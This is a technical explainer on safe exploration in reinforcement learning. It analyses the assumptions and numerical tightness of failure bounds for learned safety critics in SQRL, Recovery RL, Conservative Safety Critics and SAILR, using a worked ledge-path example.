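# What safety guarantees for exploration with learned safety critics assume

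## Safety critics and what a guarantee during training can say

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. In reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error, researchers use safety critics to block or replace risky actions during training. The agent has to try unfamiliar actions in order to improve, and on a physical machine some of those actions cause damage. This problem is called safe exploration. Since 2017, several groups have proved bounds on failures during training, but each bound is guaranteed only for systems that meet its proof's assumptions.

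### The constrained decision problem

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution of starting states. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy with a high expected return, the sum of the rewards along a run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the weight halves about every 69 steps, and 1/(1 − γ) = 100 is a rough measure of how many steps ahead still matter.

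The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average behavior in that state.

To represent safety, the environment returns a cost alongside the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines the constrained problem as maximizing expected return over the policies whose expected discounted cost J_C(π) is at most a limit d. V_C, Q_C and A_C are the same functions as before, with cost in place of reward. Often the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the episode (one run from a starting state) ends at the first failure. The undiscounted cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, so its expectation is the probability of failure,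 and a limit on that expectation is the highest failure probability allowed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) proves that limiting expected discounted cost is equivalent to limiting the failure probability averaged over time horizons, with short horizons weighted most.

### A critic on a ledge

In one example, an agent can reach the goal at the end of a path by a safe detour or by a shortcut over a ledge, from which it falls with probability 0.02. After a fall, the agent cannot climb back, and the episode ends. The detour takes longer, so the reward favors the shortcut.

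Let c(s) be the cost signal, 1 in the fallen state and 0 elsewhere. The true risk values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q_C(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[Q_C(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy takes there. The value is 1 in a failed state and the discounted average of the values one step later anywhere else. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes the right-hand side from the current critic and adjusts Q_C(s, a) to reduce its squared difference from this target. Because the target depends on the critic's own next-step prediction, information about failure spreads backward one step at a time. The value of the fallen state rises to 1 first, and the crossings that ended there then raise the value of the shortcut. With γ = 1, the detour's target is always 0. The shortcut's target is 1 in 2% of crossings and 0 in the rest,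 so the squared error is smallest when the critic predicts the average, 0.02.

A filter compares these values with a threshold before the agent acts. A threshold of 0.01 allows the detour and blocks the shortcut. Methods differ in what happens when an action is blocked. SQRL, introduced in *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead hands control to a backup policy trained only to lower the critic's value.

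The filter is only as reliable as the risk estimates it uses. Suppose the training data contain fifty crossings and no fall, which happens with probability 0.98^50, about 0.36. Every training target is then 0, so the critic assigns both routes a value of 0 and the filter allows the shortcut. This underestimate lasts until the agent falls. An overestimate can last indefinitely, because once the filter blocks the shortcut, the agent collects no new data there that could lower the estimate. Some researchers deliberately accept overestimates and train a conservative critic, whose training objective includes a term that raises its risk estimates.

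### Four kinds of guarantee

Under the word "guarantee", researchers prove four different things about such an agent.

A per-policy bound limits the expected cost, or the failure probability, of each policy that the agent runs during training. Achiam and colleagues' result is of this kind. Their algorithm changes the policy in small steps, and they show that after each step

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

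where δ is the permitted size of the step and ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The limit d holds only up to the second term, which grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). Even without that term, a limit on a policy's average is looser than a threshold on its actions. With a budget of 0.01 on the ledge path, a policy may take the shortcut in half of its episodes, since 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, while a filter with a threshold of 0.01 forbids it altogether.

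A bound on total failures covers the whole of training. If each policy just meets the budget of 0.01, the expected number of falls over 10,000 episodes is 100, without violating the per-policy bound. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) prove the two bounds separately. To bound the total, they shrink the failure budget over time in proportion to 1/√t, so the number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of steps. On the ledge path, a budget of 0.01/√k in episode k would permit about two expected falls in 10,000 episodes.

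An every-step guarantee means that, with a stated probability, no step in all of training is unsafe. If the permitted chance of any fall is 0.01, the risk of a single crossing of the ledge already exceeds it. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead use chance constraints, which tolerate a small probability of failure. They note that robust constraints, which tolerate none, may be hard to satisfy when the agent does not know how the environment responds to its actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues go further, arguing that zero failures is impossible for an agent that learns online with a failure signal as its only source of information about danger, because it has to fail a few times. An every-step guarantee therefore needs safety information from another source.

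The weakest of the four guarantees covers only the final policy. According to Wagener and colleagues, the most prominent methods for the constrained problem adjust a penalty on cost while they improve the policy, and eventually produce a safe policy with no guarantee about the ones before it. An agent that falls 500 times and then settles on the detour satisfies such a guarantee.

Many theorems qualify the guarantee further: with probability 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most χ. Here 1 − δ concerns the draw of the data, which happens once, while χ concerns each episode after that. Suppose an engineer sends the agent over the ledge 1,000 times in a test area, uses the share of falls as the critic's value, and blocks the shortcut if that share exceeds 0.01. Each crossing has a 0.02 chance of a fall, so the data contain 20 falls on average, but about 1% of such data sets contain ten or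 fewer. In that 1%, the shortcut stays open and the agent faces a 0.02 chance of falling each time it crosses. In the other 99%, the filter blocks the shortcut and the later failure probability is 0.

The guarantee doesn't limit the chance of failure when the outer event doesn't hold, so the overall chance of failure in an episode can be almost χ + δ. With χ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it can reach about 0.06. Most of that comes from δ, so a small χ helps little when δ is large. Notation differs between papers. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write ω for the outer probability, Wagener and colleagues use δ for the inner one, and in Achiam and colleagues' formula δ is a step size.

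### What SQRL and Recovery RL prove

SQRL and Recovery RL, both from October 2020, use a critic and a threshold to check the policy's actions before they reach the environment. Only SQRL comes with a theorem about failures during training.

SQRL has two phases. In pre-training the agent works on an easier task where failures are tolerable, for instance in simulation, and the critic learns from them. In fine-tuning the agent learns a new task behind the filter. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy in the fine-tuning phase has a discounted failure probability of at most the threshold ε. This is a per-policy bound, and it leaves out the failures of pre-training. They make four assumptions for this analysis, and they state that they do not make them in their experiments:

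- The critic's value is exact for every state and action that the agent has experienced.
- The pre-training data cover every state and action that comes up in fine-tuning.
- In every safe state, some action can lead to another safe state.
- No action leads to a failure state with a probability that is above zero but no larger than ε.

The last assumption does more work than its place in the list suggests. The proof uses the critic of the pre-trained policy, and that critic measures the risk of an action on the supposition that the pre-trained policy takes over afterwards. Imagine ten ledges in a row, a pre-trained policy that always takes the detour, and a threshold of 0.05. Each shortcut has a value of 0.02 and passes the filter. A newly learned policy that takes all ten falls with probability 1 − 0.98^10, about 0.18, even though the critic is exact. The fourth assumption excludes this case,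 because it does not allow a risk of 0.02 under a threshold of 0.05. It excludes it at a price. If every possible failure is more likely than the threshold, an exact critic blocks every action that could cause one, and the filtered agent never fails at all. The theorem then covers only environments without rare failures. (Strictly, the risk has to exceed ε/γ, since the critic discounts a failure one step ahead. With the default settings in the experiments, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, that is 0.143 and not 0.1, a gap that the proof does not close.)

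The third assumption is weaker than the proof requires. The filter needs an action whose value is below ε, but an action that leads to disaster 99 times in 100 satisfies the assumption. In the implementation, SQRL executes the lowest-value action when it finds none below the threshold. The implemented critic also differs from the one in the theorem. Srinivasan and colleagues compute its targets with actions from the unfiltered policy, because otherwise the critic overestimated risk so much early in training that it rejected most safe actions.

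The experiments, all in simulation, still show an effect. One task closely resembles the ledge path: an agent with noisy movements can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or walk around them. It walked around at a threshold of 0.05 and took the bridge at 0.2. During fine-tuning on this task, the SQRL agent fell in about 1% of cases. A simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to run faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with the same learning algorithm without a critic. Both rates are below the default threshold of 0.1, but the theorem does not guarantee this, because the experiments used a neural network's approximation instead of the exact critic in the first assumption.

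Thananjeyan and colleagues prove no theorem about failures in Recovery RL and leave formal guarantees to future work. They argue informally that the mechanism protects the agent if the critic is correct and the backup policy actually lowers the critic's value. They add in a supplementary note that, if the filter's behavior stopped changing after pre-training, the usual results on learning in a fixed environment would apply to the task policy, but those results concern reward rather than failures.

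The Recovery RL paper reports how often the backup policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In a simulated task of pulling a block out from among others without toppling any, this was true of over 95% of violations. The critic had flagged the danger, but the backup policy could not prevent the accident, in some cases perhaps because the critic flagged it too late. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles by camera, the backup policy was never in control when a violation occurred, because the critic missed every one. Even so, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method on the physical robot, and between 2 and 20 times as many in simulation.

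### Five premises

The proofs about safety critics rely on different combinations of five premises. SQRL's assumptions include the first two, and its setup relies on the others.

*Critic accuracy* means that the learned values are close to the true ones, or at least do not fall below them. SQRL's theorem requires the learned values to be exact. Other analyses limit the largest gap between the learned and true values over all states and actions. On the ledge path, a critic that assigns 0 to both routes has a largest error of only 0.02, yet its filter is useless, so whether an error is small depends on the threshold.

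*Sufficient data* means that the agent's experience covers the situations in which it will consult the critic, often enough to reveal the failures there. Collecting such data took twenty falls in the procedure with 1,000 crossings. Thananjeyan and colleagues also accepted failures, but in advance. For the block task, they gave the critic 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained violations they had deliberately provoked.

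*A known cost signal* means that the environment correctly reports every failure. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that failures such as a fall or a dropped object are easy to recognize even when rules for avoiding them are hard to write. On the surgical robot, however, the signal came from a neural network that Thananjeyan and colleagues had trained to detect collisions, so the critic receives no signal for a collision that the network misses.

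*Bounded model error* matters when the agent relies on a learned model of the environment or transfers a critic from one environment to another. For example, a critic that learned the ledge in calm weather has the wrong value for it in wind. SQRL transfers its critic from pre-training to fine-tuning. In one experiment the friction under the robot's feet was 25% higher in fine-tuning than in pre-training, and none of the four assumptions limits how much the two environments may differ.

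*Episodic resets* return the agent to a starting state after each episode, including one that ended in failure. Both algorithms include this step explicitly, and Wagener and colleagues likewise treat a failure as permanent only until the end of the run. In these models, a fall from the ledge is therefore final only for that episode. The next episode begins with an intact agent at the start of the path, and the expected failure rates in the theorems are averages over such fresh starts.

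## The failure bound of Conservative Safety Critics

SQRL's theorem requires an exact critic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues drop that requirement and train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Their algorithm, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), comes with a bound on each policy's failure probability throughout training. The agent needs only a binary cost signal from the environment, without a model of the environment, a backup policy or a list of unsafe states.

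### How CSC trains and filters

In each epoch of CSC, the agent runs a batch of episodes with a fixed policy, and the algorithm then uses the recorded steps to update the critic and the policy.

The critic's training objective comes from conservative Q-learning. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Such an agent tends to overestimate the reward of actions that are missing from the data, and a policy that looks for high values then picks those very actions. Conservative Q-learning counters this by pushing down the values of the actions the policy prefers. For a critic that predicts risk, the dangerous error is an underestimate, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign. Their critic minimizes

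α · (E_data[Q_C(s, a)] − E_π[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½ · E_data[(Q_C(s, a) − target)²]

The squared term is the ordinary Bellman error, with the cost signal and the discounted next value as its target. E_data averages over recorded states and actions, and E_π averages over the same states with the actions that the current policy would take there. The α term raises the risk estimates of the policy's own actions and lowers those of the recorded ones. For a critic that stores a separate number for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

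Q_C(s, a) = target + α · (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

where β(a|s) is the share of action a among the recorded actions in state s. The critic therefore adds risk to an action that the policy takes more often than the data contain it, and subtracts risk from an action that the policy takes less often.

While collecting data, the agent draws an action from its policy and executes it if the critic's value is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no draw passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The threshold changes from epoch to epoch:

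ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − F)

Here χ is the failure budget and F is the share of episodes in the previous epoch that ended in failure. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold is 0.0003 if no episodes failed in the previous epoch and 0.0001 if 2% failed. It is 0 if 3% failed and negative if more did, in which case the filter rejects every action. On the ledge path, the filter blocks the shortcut, because its risk of 0.02 is more than 60 times the highest possible threshold.

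The paper's description of the filter in practice differs slightly from its pseudocode. In the pseudocode, the agent executes the first action that passes. In the description, the agent checks all 100 draws and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk among those below the threshold, or the lowest of all if none is below it. Taken literally, this means the agent always takes the lowest-risk draw, so the threshold doesn't affect its choice.

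After the epoch, the algorithm changes the policy to increase expected reward under two constraints. One limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and the new policy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to an average of δ over the states that the old policy visits. The other keeps an estimate of the new policy's failure probability within the budget:

F + E[Â_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ χ

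Â_C is the cost advantage as estimated by the conservative critic, and the average is over states the old policy visits and actions the new policy chooses. The algorithm enforces this second constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost, and alternates between updating the multiplier and the policy.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − ω, every updated policy satisfies

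failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

- ζ is the sampling error, the gap between the failure rate F that the algorithm measured and the true failure probability of the old policy.
- Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. It enters with a minus sign, so a more pessimistic critic gives a lower bound.
- The last term is the price of changing the policy, the same term as in the bound by Achiam and colleagues, with ε_C as the largest expected cost advantage.

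The proof starts from the filter, which ensures that every executed action satisfies Q_C(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)(χ − F). The advantage is Q_C minus the value of the state. Because that value is never negative, the advantage has the same upper bound. Dividing by 1 − γ and rearranging gives F + Â_C(s, a)/(1 − γ) ≤ χ for each executed action, and therefore also on average. Bharadhwaj and colleagues then replace the measured F with the true failure probability, which adds at most ζ, and the measured Â_C with the true advantage, which subtracts Δ/(1 − γ). This intermediate result is their Lemma 1.

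The left side of the lemma is only an estimate of the new policy's failure probability, because it averages over states that the old policy visited. To bound the error of that estimate, the proof takes over an inequality from Achiam and colleagues, whose Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) algorithm has the same structure. They start from an exact identity. The difference in expected cost between two policies equals 1/(1 − γ) times the old policy's average cost advantage, taken over the states and actions of the *new* policy. The algorithm has no data from the new policy yet, so it has to use the old policy's states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the two distributions of visited states differ by at most

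(2γ / (1 − γ)) · E[D_TV]

where D_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions in a state. One changed action can take the agent to different states for the rest of the run, and this is where the factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from. A second such factor comes from the identity, since differences in cost add up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation distance to √(δ/2). Multiplying the pieces by ε_C gives √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)², and adding this to Lemma 1 gives the theorem.

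If the critic's overestimate is large enough for Δ/(1 − γ) to exceed the last term plus ζ, the terms after χ sum to less than zero, so the failure probability is at most χ. Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive a minimum value of α that is supposed to guarantee this.

### The bound with numbers in it

Bharadhwaj and colleagues do not evaluate their bound. Putting their experimental settings into their formula yields figures that the paper does not contain. They use γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and since they cap the critic at 1, they take ε_C to be at most 2. The last term is then

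√0.02 × 0.99 × 2 / 0.01² ≈ 0.1414 × 1.98 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,800

A bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. The overestimate cancels 2,800 only if Δ/0.01 exceeds it, so Δ must exceed 28, which matches the paper's own condition on Δ for these settings. But Δ is the average difference between two advantages. If the critic's values and the true failure probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, each advantage lies between −1 and 1, so Δ cannot exceed 2. The largest possible overestimate therefore subtracts 200 and leaves about 2,600. By the same reasoning, ε_C cannot exceed 1, which halves the last term to 1,400 but still leaves the bound far above 1.

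The inequality is already vacuous before the last multiplication. With these settings, it limits the difference between the two policies' state distributions to 198 × √0.005, or about 14, but two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on that scale. A KL limit of 0.01 allows the policies to differ in about 7% of action choices. Over the roughly 100 steps that matter at γ = 0.99, that is about seven changed actions, enough for the new policy to visit entirely different states.

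The next table gives the last term for other settings, with ε_C = 2.

| γ | δ | Last term | Δ needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2,800 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 10⁻⁶ | 28 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 10⁻¹² | 0.028 | 0.00028 |

A lower discount factor tightens the bound, but at γ = 0.7, the default in SQRL, a failure ten steps ahead counts for less than 3% of an immediate one. A smaller δ also tightens the bound, but keeping the last term within a budget of 0.03 requires a δ of about 10⁻¹², some ten billion times smaller than the value in the experiments. Each update could then shift about 0.00007% of the action choices, and replacing one habitual action with another would take over a million updates.

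Achiam and colleagues had met the same difficulty. A version of their update that carries the full penalty for policy change is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, but they expected its steps to be too small to be practical, so they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on KL divergence. Their settings, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, give a worst-case excess of about 5,600 times ε_C, against cost limits between 0.1 and 10. In their experiments the cost nevertheless stayed close to its limit, and in the two simplest tasks it followed the limit almost exactly, so the worst-case bound evidently does not explain the success. They also trained a predictor of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps and added its output to the cost, which provides a margin of safety much like CSC's pessimistic critic.

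Later work in the same family keeps both the inequality and the workaround. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), the step sizes given by the theory are again often very small, and the practical algorithm uses a KL limit. The worst-case bound in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same factor 1/(1 − γ)² and, like the original bound, omits the error from estimating advantages and costs from samples.

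### How much pessimism the proof asks for

The amount of overestimation depends on α, the weight of the conservative term. The paper's condition on α contains constants that nobody knows for a real task, but these drop out in the most favorable case, with unlimited data and no sampling error. What remains is

α > [2√(2δ) · γ / (1 − γ)] / R(s) for every state s, with R(s) = E_π[π(a|s)/π′(a|s) − 1]

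where π is the current policy and π′ the one before it. The numerator is the familiar 28. R(s) measures how much the last update changed the policy in state s. It is 0 where nothing changed and, for policies as close as these, about twice the KL divergence. Since the KL divergence averages at most 0.01, at least one state has an R of about 0.02 or less. The condition therefore requires an α of at least 28/0.02 = 1,400, and in any state that the update left alone it requires an infinite one.

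Bharadhwaj and colleagues used α = 0.5 and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5. Even α = 5 is 280 times too small for the proof. The nearly identical results across this hundredfold range also suggest that the degree of pessimism, on which the theorem's whole argument depends, had little effect in the experiments.

Shrinking δ makes the condition harder to satisfy, because the conservative term's overestimate comes from the difference between the two policies. As the policies move closer together, R falls faster than the numerator, so the required α grows as 1/√δ and reaches about 140,000 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

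Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in an appendix. They write that an α far above the required value would raise the risk estimates so much that hardly any action could pass the filter, and the agent would stop acting. To prevent this, they stop after 100 draws, which they say leads to constraint violations early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They treat this as an initial departure from the theorem, but by the arithmetic above, their settings never meet the theorem's condition.

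### Gaps between the proof and the algorithm

Better constants would not close every gap, because some steps of the proof describe a different procedure from the one that runs.

The first of these steps is the average in Lemma 1, which is taken over actions drawn from the new policy, while the filter checks actions drawn from the old one. Suppose the filter has blocked the shortcut throughout an epoch, so that every executed action satisfies the inequality. The reward still favors the shortcut, and the update makes it more likely. The new policy's average then includes an action that never passed the filter. The constraint in the policy update does cover the new policy's actions, so an exact solution of the update would restore the lemma even without the filter. CSC only approximates that solution, by alternating small adjustments to the policy and the penalty weight. Methods of this type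 guarantee constraint satisfaction only for the final policy, which is why Achiam and colleagues solved for a new penalty weight at every update.

The inequality also fails whenever the agent falls back on the lowest-risk draw. This is usually the case at the start, because the algorithm sets F equal to χ before the first epoch, which makes the threshold 0, and a network that estimates a probability will hardly ever output exactly 0. The same happens after any epoch in which the failure rate reached the budget. The fallback is sensible, since the agent has to do something, but the proof does not bound the risk of the action it selects, which leaves the filter without its guarantee in the epochs after the agent has failed most.

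Another mismatch is that the theorem bounds the failure probability of the new policy without the filter, while the agent runs that policy, and the algorithm measures F, with the filter on. On the ledge path, a policy that takes the shortcut half the time has a failure probability of 0.01 without the filter, but if the filter blocks every shortcut, F is 0. The proof treats this gap of 0.01 as sampling error, which should shrink with more data, but the gap stays the same however many episodes the agent runs.

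The limit δ has the same problem, because it restricts only how far the unfiltered policy can move. Suppose this policy gives the shortcut probability 0.9, and the critic's value for the shortcut is 0.00031, just above a threshold of 0.0003. The agent never takes the shortcut. If one training step lowers the value to 0.00029, the agent takes it nine times in ten, even though the KL divergence between the unfiltered policies before and after the step is 0. The inherited inequality would apply to the agent's actual behavior only if the limit covered the policy and the filter together.

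Then there is the matter of what "conservative" means. Kumar and colleagues prove that their objective gives a conservative estimate of the average value of the policy in each recorded state, and they point out that the estimate for an individual action can err in the other direction. A filter examines individual actions. Let 20% of the recorded choices at the start of the ledge path be shortcuts, some of them left over from earlier policies, and let the current policy take the shortcut 10% of the time. With α = 0.5, the formula for a critic with separate values gives

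- shortcut: 0.02 + 0.5 × (0.1/0.2 − 1) = −0.23
- detour: 0 + 0.5 × (0.9/0.8 − 1) ≈ 0.06

The policy's average estimated risk is 0.033, well above the true 0.002, so the critic is conservative in the sense of the theorem. The filter nevertheless passes the shortcut and blocks the detour. Raising the negative value to 0 would not change the order. A neural network can't set each value separately, so it would distribute the errors differently, but the objective does not prevent such reversals. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every action, but for a simpler objective without the term that favors recorded actions. They preferred the version with that term because its estimates of the policy's value are less biased. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adopted the same version for the filter, although the simpler one would have suited it better. Both results hold only in states that appear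 in the data. In their basic form, they also require a critic that can represent every update exactly.

Finally, Bharadhwaj and colleagues define the failure probability as the undiscounted cost of an episode, but the inequality they take from Achiam and colleagues concerns discounted cost, in which a failure at step t counts only γ^t. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use 500-step episodes. At γ = 0.99, a policy that fails in every episode, but never before step 349, has a discounted cost below 0.03 and satisfies the constraint. Even a tight version of the bound would therefore do little to limit late failures. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) objects to discounting in safety critics more generally, because when the critic is only approximately accurate, discounting does not preserve the ability to avoid failure at all future times, even after a threshold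 has turned the critic's values into yes-or-no decisions.

### Total failures and the cost in reward

Theorem 3 bounds the total number of failures under a shrinking budget. After T steps, the bound is on the order of √(|S| · |A| · T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

All the tasks in the paper have continuous states and actions, so |S| and |A| are both infinite. Dividing the ranges into intervals makes them finite, but still too large for the bound to be informative. The four-legged robot in the experiments has 18 degrees of freedom, and ten positions for each already give 10¹⁸ states, without counting velocities or actions. An agent can fail at most once per step, so the bound is informative only when √(|S| · |A| · T) is smaller than T, which means T must exceed |S| · |A|. For the robot, that would take more than 10¹⁸ training steps.

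The proof also sums the Theorem 1 bounds over all episodes and drops the part that contains Δ and the policy-change term. This is valid only if the overestimate outweighs the policy-change term in total, which again requires a Δ of about 28. Otherwise the dropped part adds a constant amount per episode, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

Theorem 2 bounds the gap between the policy's return and the best achievable return after T updates, and the safety constraint adds a term proportional to a factor K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)². With the paper's settings, this bound on K is about 5,600, so the theorem guarantees eventual convergence but hardly shows that the constraint slows learning only slightly. In the appendix, Bharadhwaj and colleagues remark that at γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.05 the additional term is negative for any δ above 10⁻⁸, which would mean that the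 safety constraint speeds up learning. That remark depends on the same impossible overestimate. In the experiments, however, the agents learned more slowly when the budget was stricter.

### What happened in the experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a point-shaped agent or a car with two steerable wheels has to reach a goal without getting stuck in traps. The agent or car starts with a health counter of 25, loses one unit for each step in a trap, and fails when the counter reaches 0. In two others, a robot arm pushes a block across a table. It fails in one task if the block topples, and in the other if the block's center leaves a marked rectangle. In the last task, a four-legged robot has to walk as fast as possible without falling. Each episode lasted up to 500 steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds.

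"Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration" compares CSC with four alternatives: CPO, a standard learning algorithm without constraints, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and a filter that uses the disagreement among 20 critics to measure uncertainty. CSC had fewer failures than all of them while earning similar or higher reward, and it cut the failure rate by up to 50% relative to earlier safe-exploration methods. CPO and the 20-critic filter also came close to zero failures eventually, but CSC got there much earlier in training. The budget χ was 0.03 in the main comparison, but the paper gives it as 0.05 for the fuller results in the appendix, which include the walking robot.

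The experimental results are useful and don't depend on the theorem's constants, but they don't show which part of CSC is responsible for the improvement. The comparisons vary the budget, the competing algorithm and the starting data, but no run removes only the filter or only the conservative term, and the three values of α made little difference. A filter that takes the least risky of 100 candidate actions could account for much of the improvement. The experiments also don't measure the quantity in Theorem 1, because the reported failures are those of the filtered agent.

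Lowering the failure budget χ reduced failures in every environment, but quite a few remained even at χ = 0. Some of these are unavoidable for an agent that learns about danger only by failing. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the neural network's errors early in training, which they say they cannot account for precisely in the theory. The failure rate fell below the chosen budget only after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps at 500 steps per episode, although Theorem 1 applies that limit to every policy update. The abstract of the conference version states that the constraints "are satisfied with high probability during training", whereas the preprint has the weaker "are likely to be satisfied with high probability".

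Safety early in training depends on what the critic has already learned. In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave each algorithm 1,000 recorded steps, hand-labeled as safe or unsafe, before training. All of them failed less often, and the improvement was especially clear for CSC. For the walking robot, they started every method from a controller that could already stand, and they expect CSC to fail without such assumptions on tasks where stability is hard to achieve. Pretraining also made a large difference in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), where exploration with one pretrained safety policy produced no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25. A typical failure on a pole-balancing task followed a sharp rise in disagreement among the critics, a sign that the agent had entered states where the safety policy had little training.

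## SAILR: a bound that rests on a safe backup policy

CSC has no backup policy, so its proof does not cover the moments when no proposed action passes the filter. SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement), by Wagener and colleagues, requires a backup policy that is already fairly safe, such as a braking routine for a robot, and compares every proposed action with it. With this policy, the bound on failures during training has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) instead of CSC's two, and it does not depend on how much the learned policy changes between updates.

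### The intervention rule

The rule consists of a backup policy μ, a critic Q_C and a threshold η. Here Q_C(s, a) estimates the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup policy acts from then on. When the learning policy proposes an action, the algorithm computes

A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − Q_C(s, μ)

where Q_C(s, μ) is the average estimate over the backup policy's own actions in that state. If the difference is at most η, the agent executes the proposed action. Otherwise it draws an action from the backup policy. Wagener and colleagues call the combination of learning policy and rule the shielded policy.

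SQRL, Recovery RL and CSC compare the critic's value with a threshold, which works badly in states that are already dangerous. Suppose a gust has pushed the agent to the rim of the ledge, where it falls with probability 0.5 whatever it does. A filter that blocks values above 0.01 then rejects every action. SAILR instead compares the action's risk with the backup policy's. Here the difference is 0, so SAILR does not intervene. But this rule only limits risk relative to the backup policy, so if the backup policy falls in half of all episodes, the learner may too.

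### The bound on failures during training

Wagener and colleagues call the rule σ-admissible if two conditions hold for every safe state s and every action a:

- Q_C(s, a) lies between 0 and γ.
- Q_C(s, a) + σ ≥ c(s, a) + γ · E[Q_C(s′, μ)]

If both conditions hold with σ = 0, the rule is admissible. The right-hand side of the second condition is the Bellman target, with the backup policy choosing the next action. The proof sets the critic's value of a newly failed state to 1. The estimate for an action can therefore fall below the discounted estimate one step later by at most σ. The exact risk of the backup policy meets the condition with equality, and a critic can also meet it by overestimating. Whenever the condition holds, the true risk is at most Q_C + σ/(1 − γ).

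The theorem on training safety states that, for any policy π, the shielded policy satisfies

failure probability ≤ Q_C(d₀, μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ)

where Q_C(d₀, μ) is the critic's estimate of the backup policy's risk, averaged over starting states. The failure probability is discounted.

The proof tracks the estimated risk of switching to the backup policy over an episode, starting from Q_C(d₀, μ). An action that passes the rule has an estimate at most η above the backup policy's. By the second condition, the discounted estimate one step later is at most σ above the action's estimate. Each step can therefore add at most σ + η to the expected risk. Weighting step t by γ^t and summing over all steps bounds the total increase by (σ + η)/(1 − γ).

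The bound therefore multiplies both the critic error σ and the threshold η by 100 at γ = 0.99. For the bound to stay within 0.01 of the critic's estimate for the backup policy, σ + η must be at most 0.0001. But the theorem holds for every policy from the first episode onwards, however abruptly the learning algorithm changes it. It also needs no separate failure probability for unlucky data, because σ already includes all the uncertainty about the data.

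For small σ and η, the appendix contains a tighter intermediate result,

((1 − γ) · Q_C(d₀, μ) + σ + η) / (1 − γ + σ + η)

which never exceeds 1. With a backup policy that never fails, an exact critic and η = 0.08, the theorem gives 8 and the intermediate result 0.89. The second figure is attainable. Imagine a path with a ledge at every step, where each shortcut adds 0.08 to the discounted risk. Every shortcut passes the rule, and an agent that takes them all has a discounted failure probability of exactly 0.08/0.09, or 0.89. This is the accumulation of small risks that SQRL's fourth assumption excludes. SAILR's theorem allows it and includes it in the bound.

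### The ledge path with numbers

On the original path, which has a single ledge, the shortcut's risk is 0.02. If γ = 0.99 and the fall comes one step after the choice, discounting reduces this to 0.0198. The table gives the bounds for a learner that proposes the shortcut in every episode.

| Backup policy | Critic | η | Theorem | Tighter form | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the detour | exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
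| shortcut 1 time in 10 | exact | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| always the detour | exact | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| always the detour | exact | 0.03 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| always the detour | 0 for both routes | 0 | 1.98 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

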